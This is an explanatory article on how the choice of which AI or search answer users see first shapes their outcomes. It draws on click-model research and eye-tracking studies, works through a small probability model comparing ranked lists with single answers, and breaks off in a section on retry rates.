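# When users take the first AI answer: how much depends on which answer is shown

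## What does it mean to choose an AI's answer for a user?

An AI chatbot could give many different answers to almost any question. Suppose a person types, "My lower back has been sore for a week. Should I rest it or keep moving?" The chatbot could recommend gentle movement and list the symptoms that call for a doctor, recommend several days in bed, or ask where the pain is and how it began. The person usually sees one of these answers, with no sign that the others were possible.

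A candidate response is any response that a system could show for a given prompt. Output selection is any step that decides which candidate the user sees, and the selector is the rule or model that chooses. For example, doctors generally advise people with ordinary back pain to stay active, so a user with ordinary back pain does better with a candidate that gives this advice than with one that doesn't. The stakes of selection are the difference in the user's outcome between seeing the better candidate first and seeing the worse one first. This difference is small when the candidates barely differ, or when a user who saw the worse one would soon have found the better one anyway.

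### Where the choice happens

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

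A prompt therefore has a distribution of responses. Suppose a response has a 70% chance of recommending movement, a 20% chance of asking a question back and a 10% chance of recommending bed rest. Of a thousand people who send the prompt, about a hundred will get the recommendation for bed rest, and they can't tell from the response that most people got different advice.

Developers influence which answer a user gets at several points, starting with training, which sets the probability of each answer. They often train with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human ratings or user behaviour to score responses. If the raters disliked the bed-rest advice, training might cut each later user's chance of getting it from 10% to 1%.

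More choices follow when the prompt arrives. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the most likely tokens. A developer can also have the system write N candidate answers and show the one a selector scores highest, which is called best-of-N sampling. Many products contain several models, and a default setting or an automatic router determines which one handles the prompt.

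In web search, an even earlier decision is whether to show an AI answer at all. Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on many of its result pages. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, so that changes in what people type could not affect the comparison. The share of Covid queries that got an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues note that companies rarely announce decisions about when to show AI answers. They link the increase to a change in US government policy on Covid misinformation, but two yearly snapshots are weak evidence of its cause.

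Choosing an answer also means choosing which sources to draw on, how many options to include, what order to put them in and which warnings to give. A response that describes three treatments and their drawbacks leaves more of the decision to the reader than one that names a single treatment. A system that shows only one response can therefore still present more than one view.

### How a ranked list differs

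Search engines also select what to show users. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2023) describes both search engines and language models as ranking texts. A retrieval model ranks a finite collection of documents and returns the top k, while a language model in effect ranks the infinite set of all possible texts and returns one.

The order of search results matters a good deal because users show position bias, a tendency to look at and click higher-placed results whatever their quality. In the cascade model of search, users read from the top and stop at the first result that seems good enough. But the other results stay on the screen, so users need only glance down to see the second one, and even the titles they never click hint that other answers exist.

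A list also lets a search engine show results for several meanings of an ambiguous query and leave the user to sort them out. Hamed Zamani of Microsoft pointed out in a talk summarised in *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, that this isn't possible when the interface has little room, as on a voice-only device. The system then has to guess the meaning or ask the user.

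Another difference is that a web page ranked fortieth still exists, and a user may reach it through another search engine or a link from a friend. A candidate response that isn't chosen usually disappears, and in most cases the system never wrote it out. Unless the developer generates alternatives and keeps them, nobody can later compare them with the answer the user saw.

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) suggests that users do worse when an interface doesn't lay out their options. Its experiment compared a conventional search filter, a chat interface and a hybrid of the two for finding live events. People with chat alone took longer, did worse and rated both the process and the result lower, while the hybrid performed about as well as the filter. The paper's explanation is that a filter gives people "a map of the feasible choice space", whereas a blank chat box makes them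 construct it. The chat system returned a list of events, so the experiment didn't test single answers, but chat users still tended to pick from near the top of the list.

### What the user can do next

Once an answer is on the screen, the user has several options:

- Accept it, by acting on it or simply by believing it.
- Ask a follow-up question. The first response stays in the conversation, so the next one builds on it, mistakes included.
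- Rephrase the question, which changes the distribution that the next response comes from.
- Regenerate, or retry: ask the system for a new response to the same prompt. This is normally a fresh draw from the same distribution, so an error that most candidates share will probably come back.
- Check another source, such as a website, a doctor or a different chatbot.
- Leave. From the outside, a user who leaves satisfied looks much like one who has given up.

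Two probabilities describe this behaviour. The acceptance probability, a, is the chance that a user who reads an answer settles for it. The continuation probability, c, is the chance that a user who rejects an answer looks at another. A user reaches a second answer with probability (1 − a)c, which is small if users are easily satisfied or give up quickly.

First-answer deference means settling for the first response without regenerating or checking it, and acting on it or believing it. These behaviours don't always occur together. A user may never press the retry button but still look up every claim elsewhere, or may open three web pages and still believe the chatbot. Researchers also have to study each behaviour in a different way, and a figure for one is a poor guide to the others.

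The chat company's logs record when users regenerate an answer, but users mostly check answers outside the chat, so researchers study checking through browsing records and interviews. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) reported on browsing data from March 2025 for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. People who saw an AI summary clicked through to other websites less often than people who did not. They may have misplaced their trust in the summary, or the summary may have been right and given them all they needed. Researchers can learn more about users' motives from interviews, but for far fewer people. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), one participant accepted a chatbot's answer, saying, "That actually sounds logical, so with that, it's basically already answered." Another asked the chatbot for studies to support what it had written.

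To measure whether people believe an answer, researchers need to know the right one and control what people see. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) gave participants health questions and one of three interfaces: ten ordinary links, an AI Overview or a chat assistant. Participants answered correctly less often when the Overview contained a wrong answer. Psychologists call the general pattern automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong.

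### From result lists to single answers

Search systems gave single answers before chatbots did. Early systems returned only a ranked list of documents. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) describes what later systems added: snippets (short extracts that fit the query), then direct answers, quick links, cards about people or places, and suggested queries.

A Google featured snippet is a passage from one web page, placed above the ordinary results in what search marketers call the zero position. *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search* (2019) found that paragraphs were the most common form in its sample. They are also the easiest form for a voice system to read aloud. The study considers snippets very likely to be correct because Google takes them only from highly ranked pages. That inference is shaky, since a page can rank highly and still be wrong.

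Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa spread in the early 2010s. *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (Broder and McAfee, 2023) cites an estimate that by 2022 about 42% of the US population reported using one in the previous month. Unlike a featured snippet, which appeared above a list of results, an assistant that reads out one result gives the user no list. Martin Potthast of Leipzig University observed at the Dagstuhl seminar that such systems usually give no hint that other answers exist.

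A snippet quotes an existing page, whereas a chatbot composes new text, often from many pages. According to Gienapp and colleagues, You.com's You Chat and Neeva AI were the first public search products to show generated text in place of the list of results, and Microsoft and Google soon followed. They divide a search into four steps: formulating a query, selecting sources, reading them and putting together what they say. A list of results mainly helps with the middle two, while a generated answer also covers the last, which used to be the user's job. AI Overviews show a generated answer first and keep the links on the page.

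Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein named the resulting problem in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021). They describe how search engines began by compiling sources that match a query and have been turning into "oracle machinery", which recommends one source or extracts the answer itself. Users appear to prefer this, but they argue that it has greater drawbacks for users and developers than one might expect. In a seminar talk, Potthast described the tradeoff more exactly as speed and convenience against the risk of errors and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making". In the sore back example, the reduced hypothesis space means that someone who reads one confident paragraph might never learn that there was anything to decide, whereas a reader of ten links would probably notice that the advice conflicts or that back pain has several causes.

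The case for direct answers is still strong. Broder and McAfee, writing from Google Research, argue that people judge a search engine largely by how much time and effort it takes to use, and that chatbots reduce both by accepting plain-language questions and condensing long documents. They concede that if users have to check every answer, "the time gains vanish". Much of the convenience therefore comes from skipping the checks that would catch a mistake. That is sensible for a film's running time, but it went badly for the experienced lawyer in their closing example, who accepted a chatbot's citations because they looked plausible, though the court cases did not exist.

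One defence of choosing an answer for users is that they willingly give up the choice. Claudia Hauff, Leif Azzopardi and colleagues, in a working-group chapter of *Conversational Search*, describe people who use conversational systems as giving up some control over the process in return for a perceived benefit. That description seems right, but the defence is less convincing when the interface hides what users have given up, as a voice assistant does when it reads out one answer and stops.

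A company that moves from lists to answers takes on more of the user's decision but has weaker tools for measuring how well it is doing. Established methods for measuring search quality assume a reader who works down a list, and they reuse human judgments of the same documents from one test to the next. A generated answer may be new every time, as Gienapp and colleagues note, so the old judgments do not carry over.

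### How many people see AI answers

In a Pew survey of August 2026, 77% of US adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, up from 65% in 2025, and 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45%. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, cautions that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them. Aral and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by repeating queries over an earlier period, and found that AI answered 42% of their US queries in 2024 and 67% in 2025.

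Over the same year, the number of countries where they found AI Overviews rose from 7 to 229. In most of those countries, between 55% and 70% of queries got an AI answer, but in Iceland only 7.4% did, and France, Turkey and China had no AI Overviews. Worldwide, 60% of queries phrased as questions got an AI answer, compared with 12% of queries meant to reach a particular site.

Companies report very large audiences for AI answers. Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Its Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. OpenAI puts ChatGPT at about 1.2 billion weekly users, as the Polish media site Press.pl reported in *OpenAI*. These figures can't be added together, because many people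 use more than one product and the companies count over different periods. They also don't separate people who asked for an AI answer from people who searched the web and found one at the top of the page. Surveys come closer to measuring how many people read AI answers. About 49% of US adults use chatbots and 60% read AI Overviews, according to Southern (2026), *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*.

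Many of these readers know that the answers can be wrong. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Respondents can report only the errors they noticed.

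## How do people read a ranked list?

Most clicks on a page of search results go to the top few. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, cite a 2014 estimate that the first result gets 31% of clicks and the first five get more than two-thirds. Click logs alone can't show whether people click the first result because it is first or because it is best, since search engines try to put the best results at the top. To tell the two apart, researchers have to reorder the results and see whether the clicks follow the result or stay with the position.

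### Swapping results on a live search engine

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, swapped two neighbouring results for some users of a major search engine and measured how clicks changed. One person might see page A above page B, while another with the same query saw B above A. A theory of position bias should be able to predict the click rates in one order from those in the other.

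They compared four hypotheses, including the possibility that position has no effect. Suppose that 50% of users click A when it is first and 10% click B just below it. With these invented figures, the hypotheses give different predictions for what happens when B moves to the top:

| Hypothesis | How users behave | Clicks on B, now first | Clicks on A, now second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | They click a result equally often wherever it is | 10% | 50% |
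| Indiscriminate clicking | Some (here 5%) click the first result whatever it is | 15% | 45% |
| Decaying attention | Fewer read each lower rank, whatever is above it (here half as many read the second as the first) | 20% | 25% |
| Cascade | They read from the top and leave at the first result they click | 20% | 40% |

Under the cascade model, the half of users who clicked A in the original order never read B. The 10% who clicked B all came from the other half, so one in five people who read B clicked it. When B is first, everyone reads it and 20% click. The other 80% go on to A, and half of them click it, which is 40% of all users.

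Craswell and Taylor also tested a logistic regression, which is not based on a theory of how people read. It assigns a score to each page and each position, adds the two scores and converts the total into a probability.

The cascade model best explained the data for the early ranks but did less well lower down the page. Neither indiscriminate clicking nor decaying attention explained the data well.

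The cascade model probably succeeds near the top because it takes account of what the user has already seen. Its penalty for second place is large beneath an excellent first result and small beneath a useless one, whereas the decaying-attention model applies the same penalty on every results page. Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, attribute the cascade model's weakness at the bottom mostly to its assumption that each user clicks only once, which excludes people who click the first result and then come back for the fourth.

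Position isn't the only thing that affects clicks. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) applied the same swapping method to the clickable answers that a search engine offers with a clarifying question. When there were more options, position bias was far weaker in the lower positions than in the higher ones. However, some swaps near the top did not favour the higher answer, which the paper attributes to other influences on clicks.

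### The cascade formula

Let rᵢ be the chance that a user who reads result i clicks it. To click result i, a user must first have passed over everything above it, so:

P(click on result i) = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose three pages about back pain are equally appealing, each with r = 0.5. The first gets clicks from 50% of users, the second from 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and the third from 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The remaining 12.5% of users read all three and click nothing. The third page gets a quarter as many clicks as the first, though readers find it just as appealing.

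Replacing the first page with an excellent one (r = 0.9) cuts clicks on the second page from 25% to 5%. Replacing it with a poor one (r = 0.1) raises them from 25% to 45%, even though the second page is the same in all three cases.

*A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) gives an example from the logs of a commercial search engine. When people in the UK searched for "myspace", the engine normally put uk.myspace.com first, but sometimes it put www.myspace.com first. The click rate for www.myspace.com was 97% when it was first and 11% when it was second, beneath the UK page.

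Chapelle and Zhang report that a page typically gets about half as many clicks in second place as in first. A model that applies the same discount to every page in second place fails badly in one of their examples. Their logistic model, trained on sessions in which the page was lower down, predicted a click rate of 21% in first place. Their own model, which considers what was above the page, predicted 95%. The example is extreme because they found it by looking for large prediction errors. The query also came from people who wanted one particular site, which the page above had already given them.

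In a pure cascade, the chance that a user clicks nothing is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃), which is the same in any order, so the ranker affects which page gets the click but not whether the user clicks at all. In this model, a bad order only makes users read more, unless they click a page that turns out to be poor. The model understates the harm of bad rankings because it assumes that nobody gives up.

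### Second clicks and giving up

The assumption of one click per search is fairly accurate for common queries. In about 4 million search sessions from July 2008, Guo and colleagues found an average of 1.139 clicks per session. The average was 1.310 for the rarest queries and 1.072 for the most frequent group they tested. They had removed every session without a click, so their figures can't show how often people gave up.

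Chapelle and Zhang's dynamic Bayesian network model allows for both repeat clicks and giving up. A Bayesian network is a set of linked probabilities, some of them for things that nobody observes directly. Here the logs record only the clicks, and the model infers the rest. For each result, in order from the top:

1. A user who reads the result's title and extract finds them attractive with probability α, and clicks if so.
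2. A user who clicks finds the page itself satisfactory with probability s, and stops searching if so.
3. A user who isn't satisfied, with or without a click, reads the next result with probability γ. Otherwise the user gives up.

The model therefore separates how good a result looks from how good it is. A page with a misleading title might have a high α and a low s. The chance that a user who reads a result is satisfied by it is αs, and the chance that they go on to the next one is γ(1 − αs). The cascade model is the special case in which every click satisfies the user (s = 1) and nobody gives up before being satisfied (γ = 1).

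If α = 0.5, s = 0.6 and γ = 0.9 for each of the three back-pain pages, half the users click the first page, as before, but it satisfies only 30% of all users. Of the other 70%, nine in ten continue, so 63% of all users read the second page and 31.5% click it. About 40% reach the third page and about 20% click it. The click rates now add up to more than 100% because some people click more than once.

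Chapelle and Zhang tested their model on 58 million UK sessions. They picked pages that had appeared both in first place and lower down, held out the sessions in which the page came first, and used the remaining sessions to predict its first-place click rate with each model. Their model was the most accurate. The plain cascade model beat two models based on position alone and roughly matched the logistic model, though it could use only sessions with exactly one click.

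The predictions were best with γ = 0.9, which Chapelle and Zhang take as a sign that users are persistent. Even at that rate, only 39% of users who are not satisfied by any earlier result would reach the tenth. The value of 0.9 is a loose estimate, since γ = 1 was only slightly less accurate. The model uses the same γ for everyone and treats a user who doesn't click as unsatisfied, though Chapelle and Zhang acknowledge that someone may read the answer in the extract and leave satisfied. For a list, γ is the counterpart of the continuation probability c.

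### Trust in the ranking

Clicks show where people stopped, but not what they read beforehand. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports an eye-tracking study of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions. Half the questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician, and the rest asked for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. In the first phase, the researchers got comprehensive eye-movement data from 29 of 34 participants.

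On average the students read from the top down, but less strictly than in the cascade model. They looked at the first two results almost equally often, usually straight away, and paid much less attention to results they had to scroll to see. In 57% of the cases in which they clicked the first result, they had already looked at the second, which never happens in the model.

The students still clicked the first result far more often than the second. Saving effort doesn't explain this well when someone has read both, because clicking either takes the same effort. The remaining possibilities are that the first result was usually better, or that the students trusted Google's order.

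To separate these, Joachims and colleagues ran a second phase in which some students saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. They recruited 22 people and got usable eye-tracking data from 16, six in the normal group and five in each of the others. None of the students suspected any manipulation. Separate judges assessed how relevant each result looked from its title and extract.

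If students had ignored position, they should have clicked the more relevant of the top two results equally often whether it came first or second. In the normal condition, when students clicked just one of the two, they chose the first result in 19 of the 20 searches where the judges preferred it, but the second in only 2 of the 7 where the judges preferred that one.

In the swapped condition, the page that Google had ranked second appeared on top. When the judges preferred the lower result there, the top one still got 10 of 17 single clicks. This helps to answer the objection that Google's first result may really have been better, despite the judges' opinion, and that the students clicked it because they noticed.

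These counts are small, and each student contributed several searches, so the clicks aren't independent, although the paper's statistical test assumes they are. The counts are still reasonable evidence that people treat rank as a sign of quality. Doing so isn't necessarily a mistake, because a title and a short extract don't reveal much about a page, and a student who has usually found Google's first result to be the best has some reason to choose it when unsure. Effort probably matters too, since in the other 43% of cases the students clicked the first result without looking at the second.

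*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) similarly reports that students' choices were strongly biased towards higher links, even when the extracts were less relevant. This shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because all five people who wrote the 2005 paper also worked on this one, and it used the same three conditions.

Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the design in Hamburg in April 2016, with new questions and 25 students. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in its normal place and about 55% when it was second. But relevance affected what people clicked much more than position did, while position had the stronger effect on what they looked at. The researchers suggest that users had become more skilled in the decade between the studies, or that their participants, mostly students of library and information studies, were unusually good at searching.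 The way relevance was measured may also have contributed, because the students rated the results themselves after each task and may have given higher ratings to pages that had already helped them.

### When the best result is at the bottom

The reversed lists show how people respond to a bad ranking. Joachims and colleagues found that students given these lists read more results and clicked lower on the page. The average rank of a clicked result rose from 2.66 to 4.03, but clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. In a pure cascade, the order doesn't affect whether people click, so the fall suggests that some students gave up on the list or tried another query. Reading more didn't fully make up for the bad order among those who did click. Among clicks on the top five positions, students with reversed lists chose results that the judges considered less relevant.

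Pan and colleagues likewise report that students examined the worse lists more closely but were less successful. Guan and Cutrell (2007) found the same in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*. When they moved the result people needed lower on the first page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for information rather than a particular site.

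The ranking can therefore cause people to miss an answer that is on the page. How much this matters depends on how good the other results are. Schultheiß and colleagues cite a comparison in which top results were only slightly more relevant than those much further down, and in such cases it matters little which result people choose.

Many people also recover from a bad ranking. In the Hamburg experiment, students with reversed lists looked at the results page for an average of 37.6 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds for the normal order. About half of them clicked the result that Google had ranked first, which was now tenth but still on the same page.

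## How can the two formats be compared in numbers?

A chatbot user who gets a bad answer has no better one further down the screen, unlike the students with reversed lists. A small model illustrates how much this matters. It uses the cascade idea that people read in order and stop at the first answer they accept. Its inputs are invented, so its results show how the quantities depend on one another, not how real users behave.

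### Two answers about back pain

Suppose there are two candidate responses to the question about back pain. The good one recommends gentle movement and the bad one recommends several days in bed. A selector decides which comes first, and then:

1. The user reads the first answer and settles for it with probability a_G if it is good, or a_B if it is bad.
2. A user who rejects it goes on to the other answer with probability c, and otherwise leaves with neither.
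3. A user who reads the second answer accepts it as readily as if it had come first.

A list has a high c, because the second answer is already on the screen. A pure single answer has c = 0.

If the good answer comes first, the user ends up with it with probability a_G. If it comes second, the user has to reject the bad answer, continue and then accept the good one, which has probability (1 − a_B) × c × a_G. The difference is the stakes of selection for getting the good answer:

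a_G − (1 − a_B)c·a_G = a_G[1 − c(1 − a_B)]

The same reasoning gives the stakes for ending up with the bad answer:

a_B − (1 − a_G)c·a_B = a_B[1 − c(1 − a_G)]

The first formula measures lost benefit, the drop in the chance of getting good advice when the bad answer comes first. The second measures accepted harm, the rise in the chance of following bad advice. The two can differ because users may reject every answer. For example, someone who distrusts the advice about bed rest and closes the chat misses the good advice but doesn't follow the bad advice either.

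Search researchers use similar models to score rankings, though they don't all define continuation in the same way. *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) describes a framework in which the continuation probability is the chance that a user who has inspected one result goes on to the next, whatever they thought of it. That corresponds to (1 − a)c here, since c covers only users who rejected what they read. Expected reciprocal rank, one of the measures in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), is closer to the model here. It assumes that users are more likely to stop at a relevant result, and its general form has a separate parameter for their patience.

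### A discerning user and a deferential one

Suppose both kinds of user accept the good answer 80% of the time (a_G = 0.8). For the list, let c = 0.9, the value that best fitted Chapelle and Zhang's search logs. A discerning user accepts the bad answer 30% of the time (a_B = 0.3), while a deferential user accepts it as often as the good one (a_B = 0.8).

| | Stakes in a list | Stakes with one answer | Ratio |
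|---|---|---|---|
| Lost benefit, discerning user | 0.296 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Lost benefit, deferential user | 0.656 | 0.8 | 1.22 |
| Accepted harm, discerning user | 0.246 | 0.3 | 1.22 |
| Accepted harm, deferential user | 0.656 | 0.8 | 1.22 |

An example with 1,000 users who see the bad answer first shows the benefit lost by removing the list. If they are discerning, 700 reject the bad answer, 630 of those read the second answer, and 504 accept it. Without the list, those 504 would not get the good answer. If they are deferential, only 200 reject the bad answer and 144 end up with the good one, so removing the list deprives far fewer users of it.

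In general, the chance of recovering from a bad first answer is c × a_G × (1 − a_B). It is high only for people who reject bad answers and accept good ones, so someone who distrusts every answer also gains little from a list.

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study a related case, systems that narrow down the options an expert may choose from. They define harm so that it can occur only when the expert would have decided correctly without the system. Narrowing the options can still raise average accuracy because it also removes wrong ones, and in their experiments they found a tradeoff between accuracy and this kind of harm.

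By contrast, the ratio for accepted harm is 1 / [1 − c(1 − a_G)], which doesn't contain a_B, so it is 1.22 for both users. With one answer, accepted harm is 0.3 for the discerning user and 0.8 for the deferential one. Replacing the list with a single answer adds 0.054 to the discerning user's accepted harm, while making that user deferential adds 0.41 in a list and 0.5 with one answer. If the concern is that people will follow bad advice, how readily they accept it matters more than how many answers they see.

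The stakes are slightly higher with one answer than with a list. A user who sees the bad answer first accepts it with probability a_B in either format, so the increase comes from the case where the good answer is first. A user shown only the good answer can't accept a bad one, whereas a list user can pass over the good answer and accept the bad one below it.

Experiments suggest that the deferential user is realistic. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that without feedback, people relied on a consistently wrong assistant no less than on a consistently right one. In an experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people who consulted a chatbot about reasoning puzzles followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. If users applied those rates to a list with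 c = 0.9, the lost benefit would be 0.76, compared with 0.93 for a single answer. The ratio is again 1.22, because these users would rarely reach the second answer.

### Discernment and scepticism

A low a_B can mean that a user is good at spotting errors, or just that the user is hard to persuade. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. They call the rate at which people follow correct advice the hit rate and the rate at which people follow incorrect advice the false-alarm rate, which correspond to a_G and a_B. The ability to tell the two kinds of advice apart is then:

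d′ = z(a_G) − z(a_B)

The function z converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) = 0.84. Response bias is a separate measure of how readily someone accepts advice of either kind. The discerning user above has a d′ of 1.37, and the deferential user's is zero.

Berger and colleagues applied this to ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and detecting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43, and Shaw and Nave's rates give about 0.62. In both cases, people were only modestly good at telling good advice from bad, but Shaw and Nave's participants accepted far more of both.

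The difference may come largely from whether people already had an answer of their own. Berger and colleagues counted cases in which a person's judgment conflicted with the AI's, while Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to ask for help and may not have had an answer yet. If so, chatbot users are probably more like Shaw and Nave's participants when they ask about an unfamiliar subject.

More scepticism isn't always an improvement. In one dataset, on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own only 51%. Berger and colleagues conclude that these people would have done better to take more of the AI's advice, even if they stayed just as bad at spotting its mistakes.

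### When a second answer does harm

Whether a list helps overall also depends on how often the selector is right. Suppose that it puts the good answer first with probability q. Compared with a single answer, the list then has two effects:

- It rescues users who reject a bad first answer and accept the good one below it. Their share is (1 − q) × c × (1 − a_B) × a_G.
- It misleads users who reject a good first answer and accept the bad one below it. Their share is q × c × (1 − a_G) × a_B.

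With a selector that is right 90% of the time, the list rescues about 5.0% of discerning users and misleads 4.9%, so the two effects nearly cancel. It rescues only 1.4% of deferential users and misleads 13%. If rescuing a user matters as much as misleading one, a list is worse for deferential users whenever the selector is right more than half the time.

The example exaggerates the danger because it assumes that a good first answer always has a bad one beneath it. In a real list, the second result is often good too. But it still seems right that extra options help people who can judge them and give others another chance to choose badly.

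Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. An algorithm ranks n items and shows its top k to a person, who picks one. Both have imperfect knowledge of which item is best. Showing one item leaves the decision to the algorithm, and showing all n leaves it to the person.

They prove that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and the person ranks the items independently, the best item is more likely to be chosen when the algorithm shows two items than when either chooses alone. The person sometimes catches the algorithm's mistakes, and the algorithm removes some options the person would have wrongly chosen. But if the person is fully anchored, that is, treats the algorithm's order as correct and departs from it only by accident, showing more than one item is always worse than letting the algorithm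 choose, because the person adds errors but no information.

Both effects show up in a case with three items. Suppose the algorithm gets the whole order right 49% of the time, and a person judging independently would do the same. The algorithm alone then picks the best item 67% of the time. The success rate rises only slightly, to 69%, if the algorithm shows its top two items to the independent person. It falls to 55% if the algorithm shows them to a fully anchored person whose choices are just as noisy.

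Donahue and colleagues also simulated partial anchoring. Showing two items could still work better than showing one if the anchoring was weak, but with stronger anchoring, showing only one was sometimes best. The students in the earlier eye-tracking studies were probably partially anchored, since they tended to click Google's first result even when the second looked more relevant.

### When the alternatives share the mistake

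So far, a user who rejects the bad answer and continues always finds the good one. That is too generous if the answers come from the same source and tend to be wrong in the same way. Let g be the chance that the second answer is good. The chance of recovery becomes:

(1 − a_B) × c × g × a_G

With g = 1, the discerning user recovers from a bad first answer with probability 0.504. With g = 0.3, that probability falls to 0.151. The other 70% of second answers are bad, and the user accepts some of them, so the chance of ending up with bad advice rises from 0.3 to 0.43. The list then helps only slightly more people than it misleads, even though the users are discerning and the first answer was bad.

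AI answers may often be correlated in this way. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when two small open models attempted the same problems repeatedly, 47% of wrong answers on a maths test matched an earlier wrong answer. Asking a different company's chatbot may help less than one would hope, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models, especially accurate ones, also make the same mistakes.

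A retry button may therefore help fewer users than a list, because few people may press it and the new answer may be no better. If one in ten discerning users who reject an answer try again (c = 0.1) and 30% of new answers are good, about 17 in a thousand users shown a bad answer will recover, compared with 504 with the original list.

### What the model leaves out

Multiplying by c(1 − a) for each answer the user has to pass extends the model to longer lists. A list protects people only if a good answer is near the top. If every answer above the good one is bad, a discerning user reaches and accepts the good one with probability 0.504 when it is second, 0.32 when it is third and 0.013 when it is tenth. In the last case, the user accepts one of the nine bad answers with probability 0.80.

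Real readers can do better than this, as many of the Hamburg students did with their reversed lists. The other results on those pages weren't all bad, and the students could scan the titles and compare them before choosing. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) calls the literal cascade model "easy to refute". The marketplace's customers were looking for professionals to hire, and some contacted several, scrolled back up the list, or left without contacting anyone or reading to the end.

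The continuation probability will also differ between questions. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) suggests that people with a high-stakes task, such as a medical search, may keep reading even when the results are poor. Someone frightened by their back pain might therefore have a higher c than someone who is just curious.

The model leaves out follow-up questions, which are a large part of what a chatbot offers in place of a list. Their value probably depends on what the user says. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had two GPT-5-series models revise their own answers to a set of test questions, and accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues had more success with feedback on what was wrong. With the previous answer in view, this feedback cut the rate at which models repeated the same wrong answer from 62.8% to 35.9%. A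 user who can say "I've read that bed rest makes it worse" may recover from a wrong first answer without a list, but that again favours people who already know enough to be suspicious.

The comparison also omits what users do when they accept neither answer. Many have their own idea, and if it is good, they lose little by rejecting both answers. Others would be better off admitting that they don't know, but a bad answer can make them less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to wrong AI advice made people less willing to suspend judgment and lowered their accuracy.

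Perhaps the most important simplification is that a_B is the same in both formats. Seeing a second answer that recommends movement might make a user doubt the first, which recommends bed rest, before deciding whether to accept it. Some evidence suggests that design can have this kind of effect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an AI that makes recommendations with one that helps users test hypotheses, and argues that the design of the interaction can shift how much evidence people require, even if they are experts and their overall performance looks the same.

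If a discerning user's a_B were 0.3 in a list but 0.5 with nothing to compare the answer with, the accepted harm would be 0.246 in the list and 0.5 with a single answer, a ratio of 2.0 instead of 1.22. The lost benefit with a single answer would stay at 0.8, because a user who sees only the bad answer can't get the good one, however sceptical they are.

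## How often do people look past the first AI answer?

The values of a and c in the model were invented. Real values are hard to get because no single record follows a user from the first answer to the final decision. Chat logs miss most checking, and browsing records usually don't include the conversation. The two kinds of record also cover different people doing different things, so adding their rates together would not give c.

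### Asking for a new response

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, define the retry rate as the share of a chatbot's responses that users regenerate at least once. If R is the set of all responses, and G(r) is 1 when a user has regenerated response r and 0 otherwise, then:

Retry rate = (1 / |R|) × Σ G(r)

If users regenerate 12 of 100 responses, the rate is 12%, even if one user regenerates the same response five times.

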